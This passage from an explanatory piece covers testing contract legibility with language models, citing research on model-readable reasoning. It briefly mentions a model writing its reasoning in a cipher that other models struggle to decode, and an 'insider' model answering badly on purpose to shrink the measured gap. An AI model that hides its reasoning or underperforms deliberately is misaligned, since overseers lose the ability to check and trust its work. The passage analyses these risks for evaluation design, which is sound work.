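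The models' ranking of the contracts may carry over to people better than their figures do. If the models and the people rank all six contracts identically, which would happen by chance one time in 720, the regulator has some reason to trust the models' ranking of the other fourteen. If the rankings disagree, the models' results show only how models read contracts.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models progressively longer opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded when the small models could finish the problem. A regulator could use the same method to locate the difficulty within a contract, for example by finding how many pages a small model must read before it can work out the exit fee. The small models largely agreed on which models' reasoning was easiest to use, with a rank correlation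 of about 0.9. However, the researchers didn't test people and say that what people find legible may differ, so agreement between several models can't replace the human trial.

### How the results can mislead

A model can answer correctly about a contract it can't decode if its training data included, for example, a newspaper article about the phone company's £180 exit fee. Asking the question without the contract detects only some of these cases, because the company's name or a phrase in the contract may prompt the model to recall the article. The invented names and altered fees prevent this.

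A reader from the same model family as the writer may understand text that others can't. When a version of GPT-4.1 wrote its reasoning in a cipher, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap was smaller for outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models of one family may share habits that help with decoding, or that the newer models' safety restrictions got in the way. A company that drafts its terms with one model and tests them on another from the same developer may therefore overestimate how easily other readers can understand them.

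Today's strong models are also too good at arithmetic to stand in for a hurried borrower. They can work out the £1,250 from the page-eleven terms almost at once, so the contract would pass the test. Using weaker models and requiring immediate answers makes the test harder, but a weak model may fail for reasons that wouldn't trouble a person. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests on graduate-level science, how easy a text was to use no longer predicted how well small models could check the text, probably because they lacked the necessary facts.

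The gap compares the best that each reader can do, but Anwar and colleagues point out that simply prompting a model may fall short of that. Poor instructions can make a clear text look obscure. A tester who underestimates the outsider can find hiding where there is none, and one who underestimates the insider can miss hiding that exists. An insider could also answer badly on purpose to make the gap look smaller.

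Running one model many times can also give false confidence. A hundred runs show precisely how that model reads a contract, but not how a hundred different customers would read it. If the model misreads the clause about handset payments, it may do so every time, while customers would make a variety of mistakes.

Finally, companies may tailor their contracts to the test. If the regulator announces which model it uses, a company can revise its terms until that model finds the fee, whether or not customers can. The Etsy listings suggest that text can become easier for models to use without helping people. The regulator can make tailoring harder by keeping its models secret and changing them periodically. It should also repeat the human trial on newly written contracts, because a ranking that matched people's results before companies knew about the test may not match them afterwards.
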